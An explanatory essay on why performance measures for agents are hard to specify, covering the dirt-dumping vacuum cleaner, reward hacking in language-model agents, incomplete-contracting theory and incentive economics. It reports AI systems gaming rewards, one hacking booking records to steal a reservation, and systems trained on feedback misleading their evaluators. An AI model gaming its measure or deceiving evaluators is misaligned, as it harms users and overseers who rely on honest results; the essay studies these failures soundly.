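# Why it is hard to choose a performance measure for an agent

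## Agents and the measures that judge them

A performance measure is a rule that scores how well an agent has done its job. The agent may be a program, a robot, a person or an organisation. Anyone who builds or manages an agent needs such a rule, but the one they write down usually rewards something somewhat different from the result they want. This difference often does little harm until the agent becomes good at raising its score.

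The usual teaching example is a vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (fourth edition, 2020), a standard university textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig imagine a cleaning robot whose designer scores it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can keep raising its score on this plausible measure by repeatedly cleaning up the dirt and dumping it back on the floor, which leaves the floor no cleaner. Russell and Norvig suggest giving points for a clean floor instead.

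### What it means for an agent to do well

Russell and Norvig's textbook defines an agent very broadly, as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, such as motors, grippers or a display. They offer the word as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Describing a pocket calculator as an agent that displays 4 after somebody types "2 + 2 =" is possible, but it wouldn't help anyone understand calculators. The breadth is useful because the definition covers a taxi dispatching centre or an airport security checkpoint as well as a robot.

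As an agent acts, its surroundings pass through a sequence of states. If the agent cleans two rooms, for example, both may be dirty at first, then one clean, then both clean. A performance measure assigns a score to such a sequence. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (2010), defines a rational agent as one that, for every possible history of perceptions, selects an action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given those perceptions and whatever knowledge its designer built in. The definition refers to expected performance because no agent can foresee everything. A person who sees no traffic and starts across the street is acting rationally, even if a cargo door then falls off an airliner and kills them.

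The definition of rationality takes the performance measure as given and includes no test of whether it is a good one. If the measure is the amount of dirt collected, a robot that dumps dirt in order to collect it again is perfectly rational. The robot is not malfunctioning, and a better robot would do the same thing faster.

Outside observers set the performance measure and apply it to the agent's surroundings, rather than asking the agent how well it did. In *Intelligent Agents*, the same chapter in the first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995) explained that some agents couldn't answer and others would delude themselves, as people do when they decide they never wanted something they failed to get. The third edition makes the point more strongly: if the agent's opinion defined success, an agent could be perfectly rational just by believing it had done perfectly. A vacuum cleaner with a blocked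 dirt sensor would then get a perfect score on a dirty floor, because it would detect no dirt.

That precaution is not always enough. The amount of dirt collected is also a fact about the surroundings, not an opinion, but an agent can still increase it by dumping dirt and collecting it again.

### The vacuum cleaner over 1,000 steps

Russell and Norvig also describe a toy version of the problem, simple enough to calculate with. It has two squares, A and B, and lasts 1,000 time steps. On each step the machine can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing, and a clean square stays clean. Suppose both squares start dirty, the machine starts on A, and it has one action that the original version lacks, Dump, which puts one load of dirt back on the square beneath it.

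An honest cleaner sucks up the dirt on A, moves right and sucks up the dirt on B. After step 3 it has nothing left to do. A dumper stays on A and alternates between sucking up the dirt and dumping it back out.

At one point per pick-up, the honest cleaner, which did exactly what its owner wanted, scores 2. The dumper picks up dirt on every odd-numbered step and scores 500, the highest possible score under these rules.

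At one point per clean square per step, the honest cleaner gets 1 point after step 1, 1 more after step 2 (it is moving, and B is still dirty) and 2 points on each of the remaining 998 steps:

1 + 1 + (2 × 998) = 1,998

No machine can beat that. The dumper never cleans B, and A is clean only half the time, so it gets 500.

Two more machines help show what each score leaves out. A tidy dumper cleans both squares, then keeps dumping dirt on B and sucking it up again. A late cleaner idles for 997 steps and cleans both squares in the last three.

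| Machine | One point per pick-up | One point per clean square per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest cleaner | 2 | 1,998 |
| Late cleaner | 2 | 4 |
| Dumper | 500 | 500 |
| Tidy dumper | 500 | 1,499 |

The pick-up count gives the late cleaner the same 2 points as the honest one, although the late cleaner's owner lives with two dirty squares almost the whole time. So the count was a poor measure even before anyone added Dump. It wasn't disastrous, though, because without Dump a machine could reach the top score only by eventually cleaning both squares.

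Counting clean squares is a much better measure, but it doesn't account for unnecessary movement. Russell and Norvig's own cleaning program sucks if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square, so once the floor is clean it shuttles back and forth for ever. This doesn't lower its clean-square score. If each move loses a point, as they suggest trying, the program's 998 moves reduce its score from 1,998 to 1,000, while a machine that stops when the floor is clean scores 1,997. Whether the shuttling is rational or wasteful therefore depends on the measure.

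A harder problem is that very different behaviors can have the same average. If dirt keeps coming back, a machine that always keeps one of the two squares clean scores 1,000, and so does one that keeps both clean for 500 steps and then does nothing for the other 500. Russell and Norvig think the choice between them is a deep philosophical question, like the choice between an economy in which everyone lives in moderate poverty and one in which some have plenty and others very little. They leave the question to the reader, but a designer can't leave it open, because choosing a formula answers it even if the designer hasn't thought about it.

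### Objective, measure, proxy and reward

It is easy to slide between four different things here, and a good deal of confusion about agents comes from doing so.

The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the vacuum cleaner, it might be clean floors when people are home, no noise at night, a modest electricity bill and no dirt under the rug. The list has no obvious end, and most owners would discover some items only when the machine got them wrong.

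The performance measure is the rule that actually produces the score, for instance one point per clean square per step.

A proxy measure is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended objective, and it often serves as the performance measure. The weight of dirt in the bag is a proxy. Russell and Norvig's 1995 chapter explains that a designer might choose it because weighing the dirt is easier than finding out how clean the floor is. The clean-square count is a closer proxy, but it is still a proxy because it leaves out the noise and the rug.

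Reward is the number that training pushes a learning system to increase. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the agent receives a reward at each step and learns to make the long-run total as large as possible. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, gives the example of an office robot that gets +1 for each empty soda can it collects. Like the dirt count, this reward counts what the agent picks up, so it works only as long as the robot can't put cans back. Sutton and Barto insist that rewards must truly indicate what the designer wants accomplished. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces, they note, might find a way to take them even if doing so loses the game.

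The reward used to train an agent can differ from the performance measure, even when the designer has chosen the measure well. Suppose the owner judges the vacuum cleaner by clean squares, but the manufacturer trains it with a reward of +1 each time a dust sensor in the intake registers a pick-up. The manufacturer uses this reward because the sensor is already there and nobody has to inspect the floor. If the machine has a Dump action, training can teach it to dump dirt and pick it up again for more reward. The owner's measure is applied only afterwards, to assess how badly the machine performed.

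In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) gave each small test world a reward function that the agent receives and a separate score, the performance function, that the agent never sees. In one world the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box stands in the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but the performance function subtracts 10 points if the box is in a corner and 5 if it is against a wall. The performance function represents the intended objective, which the researchers could write down only because the world is so small. In real cases, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, neither the agent nor the designer has access to the performance function.

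### Why a capable agent makes a flawed measure worse

Optimisation pressure is how hard an agent searches for actions that raise its score, or how hard somebody pushes it towards such actions. The search needn't involve any understanding. A learning program that tries actions at random and repeats those that raise its score exerts optimisation pressure, and so does a manager with a bonus scheme.

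Suppose every machine in the two-square world has the Dump action and earns one point per pick-up. A machine that follows the simple rule (suck if dirty, otherwise move) never dumps anything. A machine that looks one action ahead has no reason to dump either, because Dump earns nothing by itself. A machine that looks two actions ahead finds that Dump followed by Suck earns a point, and that no other pair of actions does on a clean floor, so it starts dumping. This extra step of foresight raises the score from 2 to 500, but the floor goes from almost always clean to dirty in one place half the time, or worse. If machines instead earn one point per clean square per step, the same foresight does no damage.

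So the flaw was in the measure from the start, but the weaker machines couldn't exploit it. This makes a flawed measure hard to detect by testing, since it can look fine as long as the agents being tested are poor at exploiting it. The general pattern, that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measured once it becomes a target, is called Goodhart's law. Extra abilities matter in the same way as extra foresight, because every new action is another possible way to raise the score.

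Recent experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit this pattern fairly well. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the DeepMind grid worlds as text and trained four open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Training reliably raised that reward, but the hidden score did not improve, and in some cases it fell. Çağatan and Zhao's explanation is that the models were competent enough at the start to find a locally rewarding habit early, and settled into it before they came across the behaviour the designers wanted.

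These are small models on tiny grids, and one comparison from the same work points the other way. In a world where the intended task is to follow a circuit of arrow tiles, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single tile and averaged 12.66 on the hidden score. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out the circuit without any description of the goal, completed laps and averaged 48.42. Neither model had any training on the task. So capability alone doesn't turn an agent against the intended objective, and it can help the agent guess what the designer meant. The problem arises when something, such as training on a reward, directs that capability at the score.

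### An old warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, checkers programs could already beat the people who had written them, and he asked what would happen when learning machines took on more serious work. A machine that had learned to fight from war games might win "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifice the nation's survival, if the rules of the game didn't match what the country wanted. A bottle factory instructed to maximise production might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have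 stopped it six months earlier.

Wiener limited this to machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in. The factory owner's measure was bad, but he was ruined because he went six months without knowing it. Someone who can watch a machine and stop it can start with a fairly crude measure and correct it along the way. As machines get faster, that becomes harder, and more depends on getting the measure right at the outset.

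In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig discussed this difficulty in a footnote. In the main text, they called the amount of dirt cleaned up in a shift a "plausible" measure of a cleaning agent's performance. In the footnote, they added that "you often get what you ask for", since a clever agent could start every day by carrying dirt into the room, then score well by clearing it away again. By the third edition, they discussed the problem in the main text, using the example of a robot that dumps the dirt it has already collected. They also gave a general rule that designers should measure what they want, not how they think the agent should behave.

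In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig open the vacuum passage with Wiener's warning. They add that a machine has no desires of its own, so the measure exists at first only in the mind of the designer or the users. They also question giving a machine a fixed objective, a practice they call the standard model. In *What Is AI?*, a section of the opening chapter, they find this practice in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics as well as in AI. It suits chess, where the objective comes with the game. For work in the real world, they now propose machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain about what those objectives are. They concede that almost all AI research so far has stayed within the standard model, and for most of the book they assume that somebody has specified the measure correctly.

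## Why designers cannot simply write down what they want

The assumption that somebody else will specify the measure goes back to the textbook's first edition. Northeastern University's *Peter Norvig Redefines AI Success with Call For Human-Centered Solutions* (2023) reports a talk in which Norvig said he was embarrassed by it. In 1995, the message to readers was that a professor or a boss would tell them what to maximise and the book would show them how. He now thinks that "figuring out what to do is the hard part". He had already argued in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Peter Norvig* (2021), that good optimisation algorithms exist, so the pressing questions are what exactly to optimise and whose interests it serves.

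Those questions are hard for several separate reasons, and a designer who deals with one of them still has the others.

### Goals that conflict

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig want an automated taxi driver to reach the correct destination, provide a safe, fast, legal and comfortable trip, maximise profits, save fuel, limit wear and tear on the car, and avoid disturbing other drivers. They note that some of these goals obviously conflict, so the designer will have to make tradeoffs, but they don't explain how.

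To make a tradeoff, a designer has to put a number on it. Suppose the route through town takes 20 minutes and involves four hard stops, while the ring road takes 26 minutes and involves none. If the designer treats each hard stop as one extra minute, the town route comes to 24 minutes and is the better choice, but at two minutes per stop it comes to 28 and the ring road is better. Few passengers know their own figure. After trying both routes they could probably say which they preferred, but choosing the ring road would show only that a hard stop bothers them more than an extra minute and a half. The figure also changes with the reason for the trip, since a passenger in labour will accept more hard stops to arrive sooner.

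Safety and profit are even harder to weigh against each other. Many people would refuse to put a price on a slightly higher risk of a crash, but a company that runs its taxis at 40 km/h instead of 20 has accepted one, even if nobody calculated it.

Even a single item on the list can be hard to define. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, spent a day a week for six years at the self-driving car company Waymo. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls worrying about how to define passenger comfort, or driving that doesn't "freak people out". Even legality has this problem. Crossing a double line is technically illegal in California, but she thinks there are definitely times when a car should do it.

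After deciding how to score an agent at each moment, the designer must also decide how to combine those scores over time. Suppose one cleaner leaves 5 units of dirt on the floor at all times, while another takes long breaks, so the dirt alternates between 0 and 10 units for equal periods. The average amount of dirt is 5 for both, so a plain average ranks them equally. Averaging the square of the dirt gives 25 for the steady cleaner and 50 for the other, so the steady cleaner ranks higher because a lower score is better. Both formulas are reasonable ways to express the goal "keep the floor clean".

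Combining different people's preferences is harder still because those preferences share no common unit. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) lists some of the open questions, including how to compare one person's preferences with another's, what to do about the preferences of evil people, and how to treat goods that people value because they raise their standing relative to others. Preferences also change with experience. Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average of the two, and he worries that a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

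Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that even a perfect market maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare, and that somebody who starts with little gets a low weight in it. Designers who leave the market to add up people's welfare are therefore still choosing how to weight it.

### What nobody mentions and whom nobody counts

Designers leave out many requirements because everyone takes them for granted. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, imagine a designer who wants a robot to move a mug reasonably quickly, without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer might write a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. This sensible-looking formula has no term for the mug's condition, so a robot that cracks the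 mug could still get full marks for delivering it to the right spot on time.

A longer list wouldn't fully solve this, because some of the items depend on what is in the room. Dragan used to worry about a robot that is told to clean up and finds a beautifully built house of cards, which the designer wouldn't have known to exempt.

Designers can also leave out people the agent affects. In his 2023 talk, Norvig said that a traditional approach to self-driving cars might consider only the passengers. He would add pedestrians, other drivers, and the effects on traffic patterns, unemployment and urban sprawl. The passenger's rating won't capture any of this. A car that forces its way into a queue may please its passenger, but the drivers behind can't rate the trip. In medicine, Russell lists patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospital systems and taxpayers as having a stake in a treatment.

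Norvig's real example was COMPAS, a program meant to help judges predict whether a person would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. According to Norvig, the developers had focused on accuracy and overlooked the harm that false positives do. Overall accuracy gives every error the same weight, even though a wrongly flagged defendant may lose their freedom.

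Some results appear too late to be much use in scoring an agent. Rudner and Toner consider these cases more worrying for policymakers than spectacular failures, which engineers usually catch before a system goes into use. A social media platform can see within minutes whether a recommendation kept somebody on the site. If its recommendations are drawing some users towards extremism, that may take years to show, and then only at large scale. Amazon's experimental CV-screening tool had a similar problem. It takes time to find out whether a new employee is any good, but the company already had the CVs of people it had hired, and it trained the tool on those. After several months, its engineers found that the tool was marking down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

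An agent's performance measure can also leave out later consequences. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant whose dissatisfied user ends the conversation. The assistant's task ends there, so nothing that happens later affects its score, but a disruptive answer may continue to harm the user long afterwards.

### Measuring the result or the behaviour

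There is a good case for Russell and Norvig's rule that designers should measure what they want, not how they think the agent should behave. An instruction about behaviour is only as good as the designer's forecast of the situations the agent will meet. For example, a taxi that must never cross a double line will stay stuck behind a broken-down lorry, while one judged on safe arrival has a reason to find a way round.

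An agent can also behave as required without producing the intended result. Rudner and Toner describe an organisation whose leaders want employees to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend a yearly training session. Employees will probably attend but mostly ignore it. The vacuum cleaner's dirt count went wrong in the same way.

Designers often cannot simply reward the result they want, because nobody can observe it. A teacher can record attendance but cannot see whether people understand, and even a test captures only part of their understanding. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a designer can reasonably reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it difficult to reward accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. The designer then has to reward a proxy, such as a behaviour that usually goes with the result, like leaving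 a gap for merging cars.

Asking people to judge the result doesn't solve this problem, because they judge what they can see. Dragan gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks into the booking records and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. Dragan also describes a study by researchers from Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere, who trained systems on human feedback in tasks where the correct score was known. The systems became harder to evaluate, so the evaluators thought performance was improving when it was getting worse.

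The rule also can't be absolute, since people sometimes care how an agent behaves. The taxi list, for example, includes obeying traffic laws. A passenger who asks for a legal trip hasn't received one if the car ran red lights, even if it hit nobody.

The rule works best as advice about where to start. If the wanted result shows up soon and is easy to check, the designer has little reason to score anything else. Otherwise, the designer needs a proxy and should at least know what result it stands in for. Drawing on economics, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add the less obvious advice that when one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not, it can be better to reward the measurable part less strongly than one could. For example, a big reward for speed may outweigh whatever weak signal the designer has about cooperative driving.

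### What happens to the things a measure omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when a measure that covers most of what matters fails to deliver most of the value. In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and a robot's owner prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's measure covers only J of the L attributes and rises whenever one of those J rises. The robot keeps improving its score until it approaches the highest one possible, or forever if there is no highest.

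They first prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute a little and spending the freed resources on one the score includes, so the process would not have settled.

Take a taxi company that cares about two things, with

value = √speed + √safety

and a budget of 100 units to divide between them. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The company starts with 10 units of each, worth 6.3, and scores its optimiser on speed alone. If the optimiser first spends the 80 spare units on speed, the company moves to (90, 10) and value doubles to 12.6. So far the measure looks like a success. But the optimiser can still raise its score by taking the last 10 units from safety. That brings the company to (100, 0),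 where speed is 11% higher and value has dropped to 10. An even split would have given 14.1.

The model also doesn't require the optimiser to use up the spare units first. It could start by reducing safety, and (20, 0) has twice the original speed but is worth only 4.5.

In this example, leaving out safety loses value, but the result of 10 is still better than the 6.3 the company started with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions for a much worse outcome, in which optimising any fixed, incomplete measure eventually pushes the owner's value below any given level. One condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set, meaning closed and bounded.) This condition holds, for example, if value and resource use add up across attributes,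 and extra units of each attribute bring less and less value for the resources they use, with that return eventually shrinking to nothing. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

The floor matters most. In the square-root example, safety can't go below zero, and zero safety adds nothing, so removing the last 10 units can't reduce the total by more than the 3.2 they contributed. Replacing the square roots with natural logarithms would remove this limit on the loss. Logarithms also grow more and more slowly, but they fall without limit as a quantity approaches zero.

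| Speed | Safety | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | 10.0 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | no lower limit |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |

The budget, the measure and the optimiser are the same in both columns. All that differs is how bad very low safety is. With logarithms, the company is back where it started by the time it reaches (99, 1), and from there the loss has no bottom. (To fit the theorem exactly, one would treat the logarithm of safety as the attribute, and its floor can then be as deep as one likes.)

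A designer should ask how bad each thing left out of a measure could get. A taxi company can safely leave out the colour of the seats, but not harm to pedestrians.

Choosing more carefully which attributes to include in the measure doesn't help in the long run. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the measure because well-being is extremely hard to quantify. True value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It eventually drops below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes the measure includes.

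The theorem assumes that the robot keeps optimising to the end. An optimiser that had stopped at (90, 10) would have served the taxi company well, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the result among works that discuss limiting optimisation as a safeguard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other remedies. The first requires the robot to leave every omitted attribute as it found it, so that any rise in the score is a real gain, and the taxi company ends at 12.6. The second lets the owner change the measure along the way. The company can switch from speed to safety at (90, 10), let the optimiser move units back, and turn it off at (50, 50). This works only if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the owner to react. Both remedies also require somebody, or the robot itself, to keep track of attributes that may have been left out because they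 were hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is difficult for a robot.

### Why contracts survive their gaps

People have long had to delegate work they could not fully describe. A complete contract would fix the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, and economists and lawyers have recognised for decades that writing one is routinely impossible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means it to require the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

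Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts do. Neither a lawyer nor an engineer can think of every circumstance, and covering more of them takes time and money. A court can't enforce a clause about something it can't verify, and an engineer can't use a reward that no known technique can make a system learn. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties to a contract may expect to know more later and renegotiate, just as a designer may plan to revise a reward. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

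Human contracts still work fairly well. Suppose a woman is paid a fixed sum per box to carry boxes across a room, and one day a vase of water stands in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. If she broke it, her employer might charge her for it or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel bad. Courts and custom also read terms into an agreement that nobody wrote down, which lawyers call implied terms. The employer relies on these terms because he knows he will have forgotten something. They also protect the worker, who can be confident that no court will expect her to finish the job if he locks her out.

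A robot that is rewarded for each box and not penalized for breaking a vase will go straight through a vase in its path. Its reward has the same gap as the woman's contract, but nothing outside the reward fills it. Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible doesn't adequately fill the gap either, because breaking the vase doesn't matter if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think programming in all of a community's norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that any robust solution will need a way for the machine to consult norms from outside its reward, as the woman does.

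The comparison makes people look slightly better than they are, since they also exploit gaps when they have something to gain and nobody is likely to notice. Implied terms work partly because a worker, unlike a robot, has a job and a reputation to lose.

### What a language model's understanding settles

The robot that ignores the vase was a fair example in 2018, but it is less convincing now that language models have learned a great deal about vases. Dragan concedes the same about her own example. Nine or ten years earlier, she worried that a robot wouldn't spare the house of cards, but by 2024 she could describe the scene to Gemini, Google's language model, and it would infer that the person probably cared about the cards. Designers can therefore leave many constraints unstated, at least when the constraint is common knowledge and the model detects that it applies.

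Models do less well when they have to look for the missing requirement. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated requests of the kind people make to a phone. In one, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can listen to a podcast together, with one earbud each. The model has to notice that this requires mono sound, that the user's left-right balance is well off centre, and that switching to mono pauses the podcast. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios, although on average it met 72.7% of the requirements in each. These figures probably understate what models can do now. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, who work at the data-labelling company Labelbox, kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed. The models also couldn't ask the user questions, and their makers have since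 released newer ones.

The problem persists with newer models. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 real sessions between people and coding agents. In 56% of them, the user's first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. The project itself contained enough information for an agent to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

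Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks in which a simulated user doesn't know all the requirements but the agent can discover them. In their running example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The agent can see from the logs that the timed-out payments usually went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Eight leading models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks when given every requirement. When they were given only the user's partial instruction and told to treat it as evidence and investigate, each model's success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, and the best completed 28%. Models told to follow the instruction literally did even worse.

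The test is severe because success means meeting all five requirements of a task, and the opening instruction never covers more than two. The models tested also didn't include any version of Claude or Gemini. Even so, in 21 of the 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues audited, the agent never fixed a violation that its own check had displayed.

Better models may well close much of this gap, but some difficulties would remain even for a model that understood every instruction perfectly. A passenger who says "take me to the airport" hasn't decided how much hard braking they would accept to arrive five minutes sooner, so the model can't find that answer in the instruction. The passenger also has no authority to decide how much pedestrians' interests count.

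A model can also understand what people want without being trained to pursue it. Dragan now worries that a model will know perfectly well that people wouldn't approve of something, "but that's not the optimization target we give it". Developers train models on a reward derived from human feedback, and that reward can differ from the model's own best account of what people want. Dragan finds it promising to ask the model for that account and use it as the target, but she reports that a model's answers could flip with the wording of the question. One model was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It answered no when it had to explain itself and yes when it didn't. Her example dates from 2024, and newer models may be more consistent.

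Writing the target in ordinary language doesn't remove the gap between what designers want and what they specify. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that are rewarded according to written criteria and learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion but miss its meaning. A model rewarded for completeness, for instance, may learn to write long answers with little in them. Good behaviour doesn't prove that a model understood the task either, since Çağatan and Zhao found that some apparently safe behaviour in their grid worlds came from a model's misunderstanding.

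People can understand the purpose of their work and still pursue the measure. Dragan remarks that some software engineers aim to ship changes so that they can get promoted, though they presumably know what their code is for.

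## What makes a proxy measure good or bad

Designers choose many proxies by noticing that a measurable quantity rises and falls with the thing they want, and then rewarding that quantity. For example, whoever started promoting engineers for shipping changes presumably thought it sensible because the engineers who shipped most had been the most useful.

People may choose a proxy measure because they saw it correlate with their goal when nobody was trying to raise it, but the correlation may not hold once someone tries. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Students then have a reason to ask questions that waste everyone's time, and the class may learn less than before.

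The number of questions students asked would have been a poor measure of learning even if the two had been more strongly correlated. Suppose that before the announcement each student asked exactly as many questions as their interest prompted, and learned in proportion to that interest, so that the correlation was perfect. Students can still ask pointless questions more easily than they can make themselves more interested. The teacher's records from before the announcement contain no pointless questions, so the teacher couldn't have learned from them how such questions affect a lesson, however careful the analysis.

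A proxy for a proxy is even riskier, because two things can both correlate with a third without correlating with each other. Manheim notes that tall people and well-coordinated people are both better at basketball, yet taller people tend to be less coordinated. A scout who chose players by height to find coordinated ones would tend to find less coordinated ones.

### The angle between value and measure

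The quality of a proxy measure depends on how the measure and the intended objective each respond when the agent changes what it does. The economist George Baker built a theory of incentives on this idea. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that contracts that pay an agent for something other than what the employer wants generally fall short of the best possible result, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) described a performance measure by two numbers, distortion and risk. Distortion is the degree to which the actions that raise the measure differ from those that serve the intended objective. Risk comes from the part of the score that the agent can't control.

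A small version of the model is easy to work by hand. An employee chooses how much of two kinds of effort, x and y, to put in. The employer gets value x + y, which one can write as (1, 1), but the measure counts only x, so it is (1, 0). Effort costs the employee (x² + y²)/2, which means that each extra unit is harder than the last. The surplus is the value minus the cost of the effort. (The employee's pay drops out, since it only moves money from one of them to the other.)

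The best possible choice is one unit of each effort, which produces value 2 at a cost of 1 and leaves a surplus of 1. Now let the employer pay a bonus of b per point on the measure. The employee puts in b units of x and no y, so

surplus = b − b²/2

The employer's best choice is b = 1, which yields a surplus of ½, half of what is attainable.

Drawn as arrows, (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45° apart. With this cost of effort, the best attainable share of the surplus is the square of the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is three quarters at 30°, a half at 45° and a quarter at 60°. The lengths of the arrows don't matter, because the employer can adjust the bonus per point. Counting in pence instead of pounds multiplies the score by 100, so the employer divides the bonus per point by 100.

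A proxy measure is useless when improving it brings no progress toward the real goal. The management scholar Steven Kerr described a case close to this in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). An insurance company wanted its staff to pay claims accurately, and it checked their work by tracking returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain when they get too little but usually keep quiet when they get too much, so the staff had an incentive to pay doubtful claims generously.

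Let x be care in working out what a customer is owed, and y be generosity with doubtful claims. Suppose a unit of either reduces complaints by one, so the measure is (1, 1). A unit of care saves the company 1, but a unit of generosity costs it 1, so the value is (1, −1). A bonus of b gets b units of each. The gain from care and the loss from generosity cancel out, leaving only the cost of the effort, b², so any bonus is harmful and a bigger one does more harm.

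The angle for the real company was probably less than 90°, but the example shows how badly past correlation can mislead. Before anyone's pay depended on complaints, the clerks who received the fewest may well have been the careful ones, because nobody yet had a reason to overpay.

Luck in the score also makes a measure worse. A bonus on a noisy measure makes the employee's income uncertain, and a cautious employee has to be paid more to accept that. In the usual version of the model this costs Rb²/2, where R is larger if the measure is noisier or the employee more cautious. If a noisy measure responds to both kinds of effort, (1, 1), the surplus is 2b − b² − Rb²/2, which is 2/(2 + R) at the best bonus. At R = 1 that is two thirds, compared with ½ from the accurate count of x alone. The accurate count gives the larger surplus only when R is above 2. So a supervisor's rough impression of the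 whole job can be a better basis for pay than an exact count of part of it.

### When weak incentives are best

In the first example, paying for x did not affect y, because effort on one did not make effort on the other harder. Usually the two efforts compete. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication in favour of the narrow skills on the test, and thought a fixed wage would be better. Kerr had made a similar complaint about universities, which hope for good teaching but reward research.

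Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. If the test measures basic skills without error, the best bonus equals the value of an extra unit of tested teaching minus the value of the untested teaching that the teacher gives up to provide it.

| Effect of one more unit of tested teaching on the untested kind | Value of a unit of untested teaching | Best bonus per unit of tested teaching |
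| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds half a unit | 1 | 1.5 |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Takes away half a unit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Takes away a whole unit | 1 | 0 |
| Takes away three quarters of a unit | 2 | −0.5 |

In every row, a unit of tested teaching is worth 1 and the test is perfectly accurate. Yet in the last row, the school would do better to penalise good test results. Whether to pay for something depends on how well one can measure the other things the agent might be doing instead.

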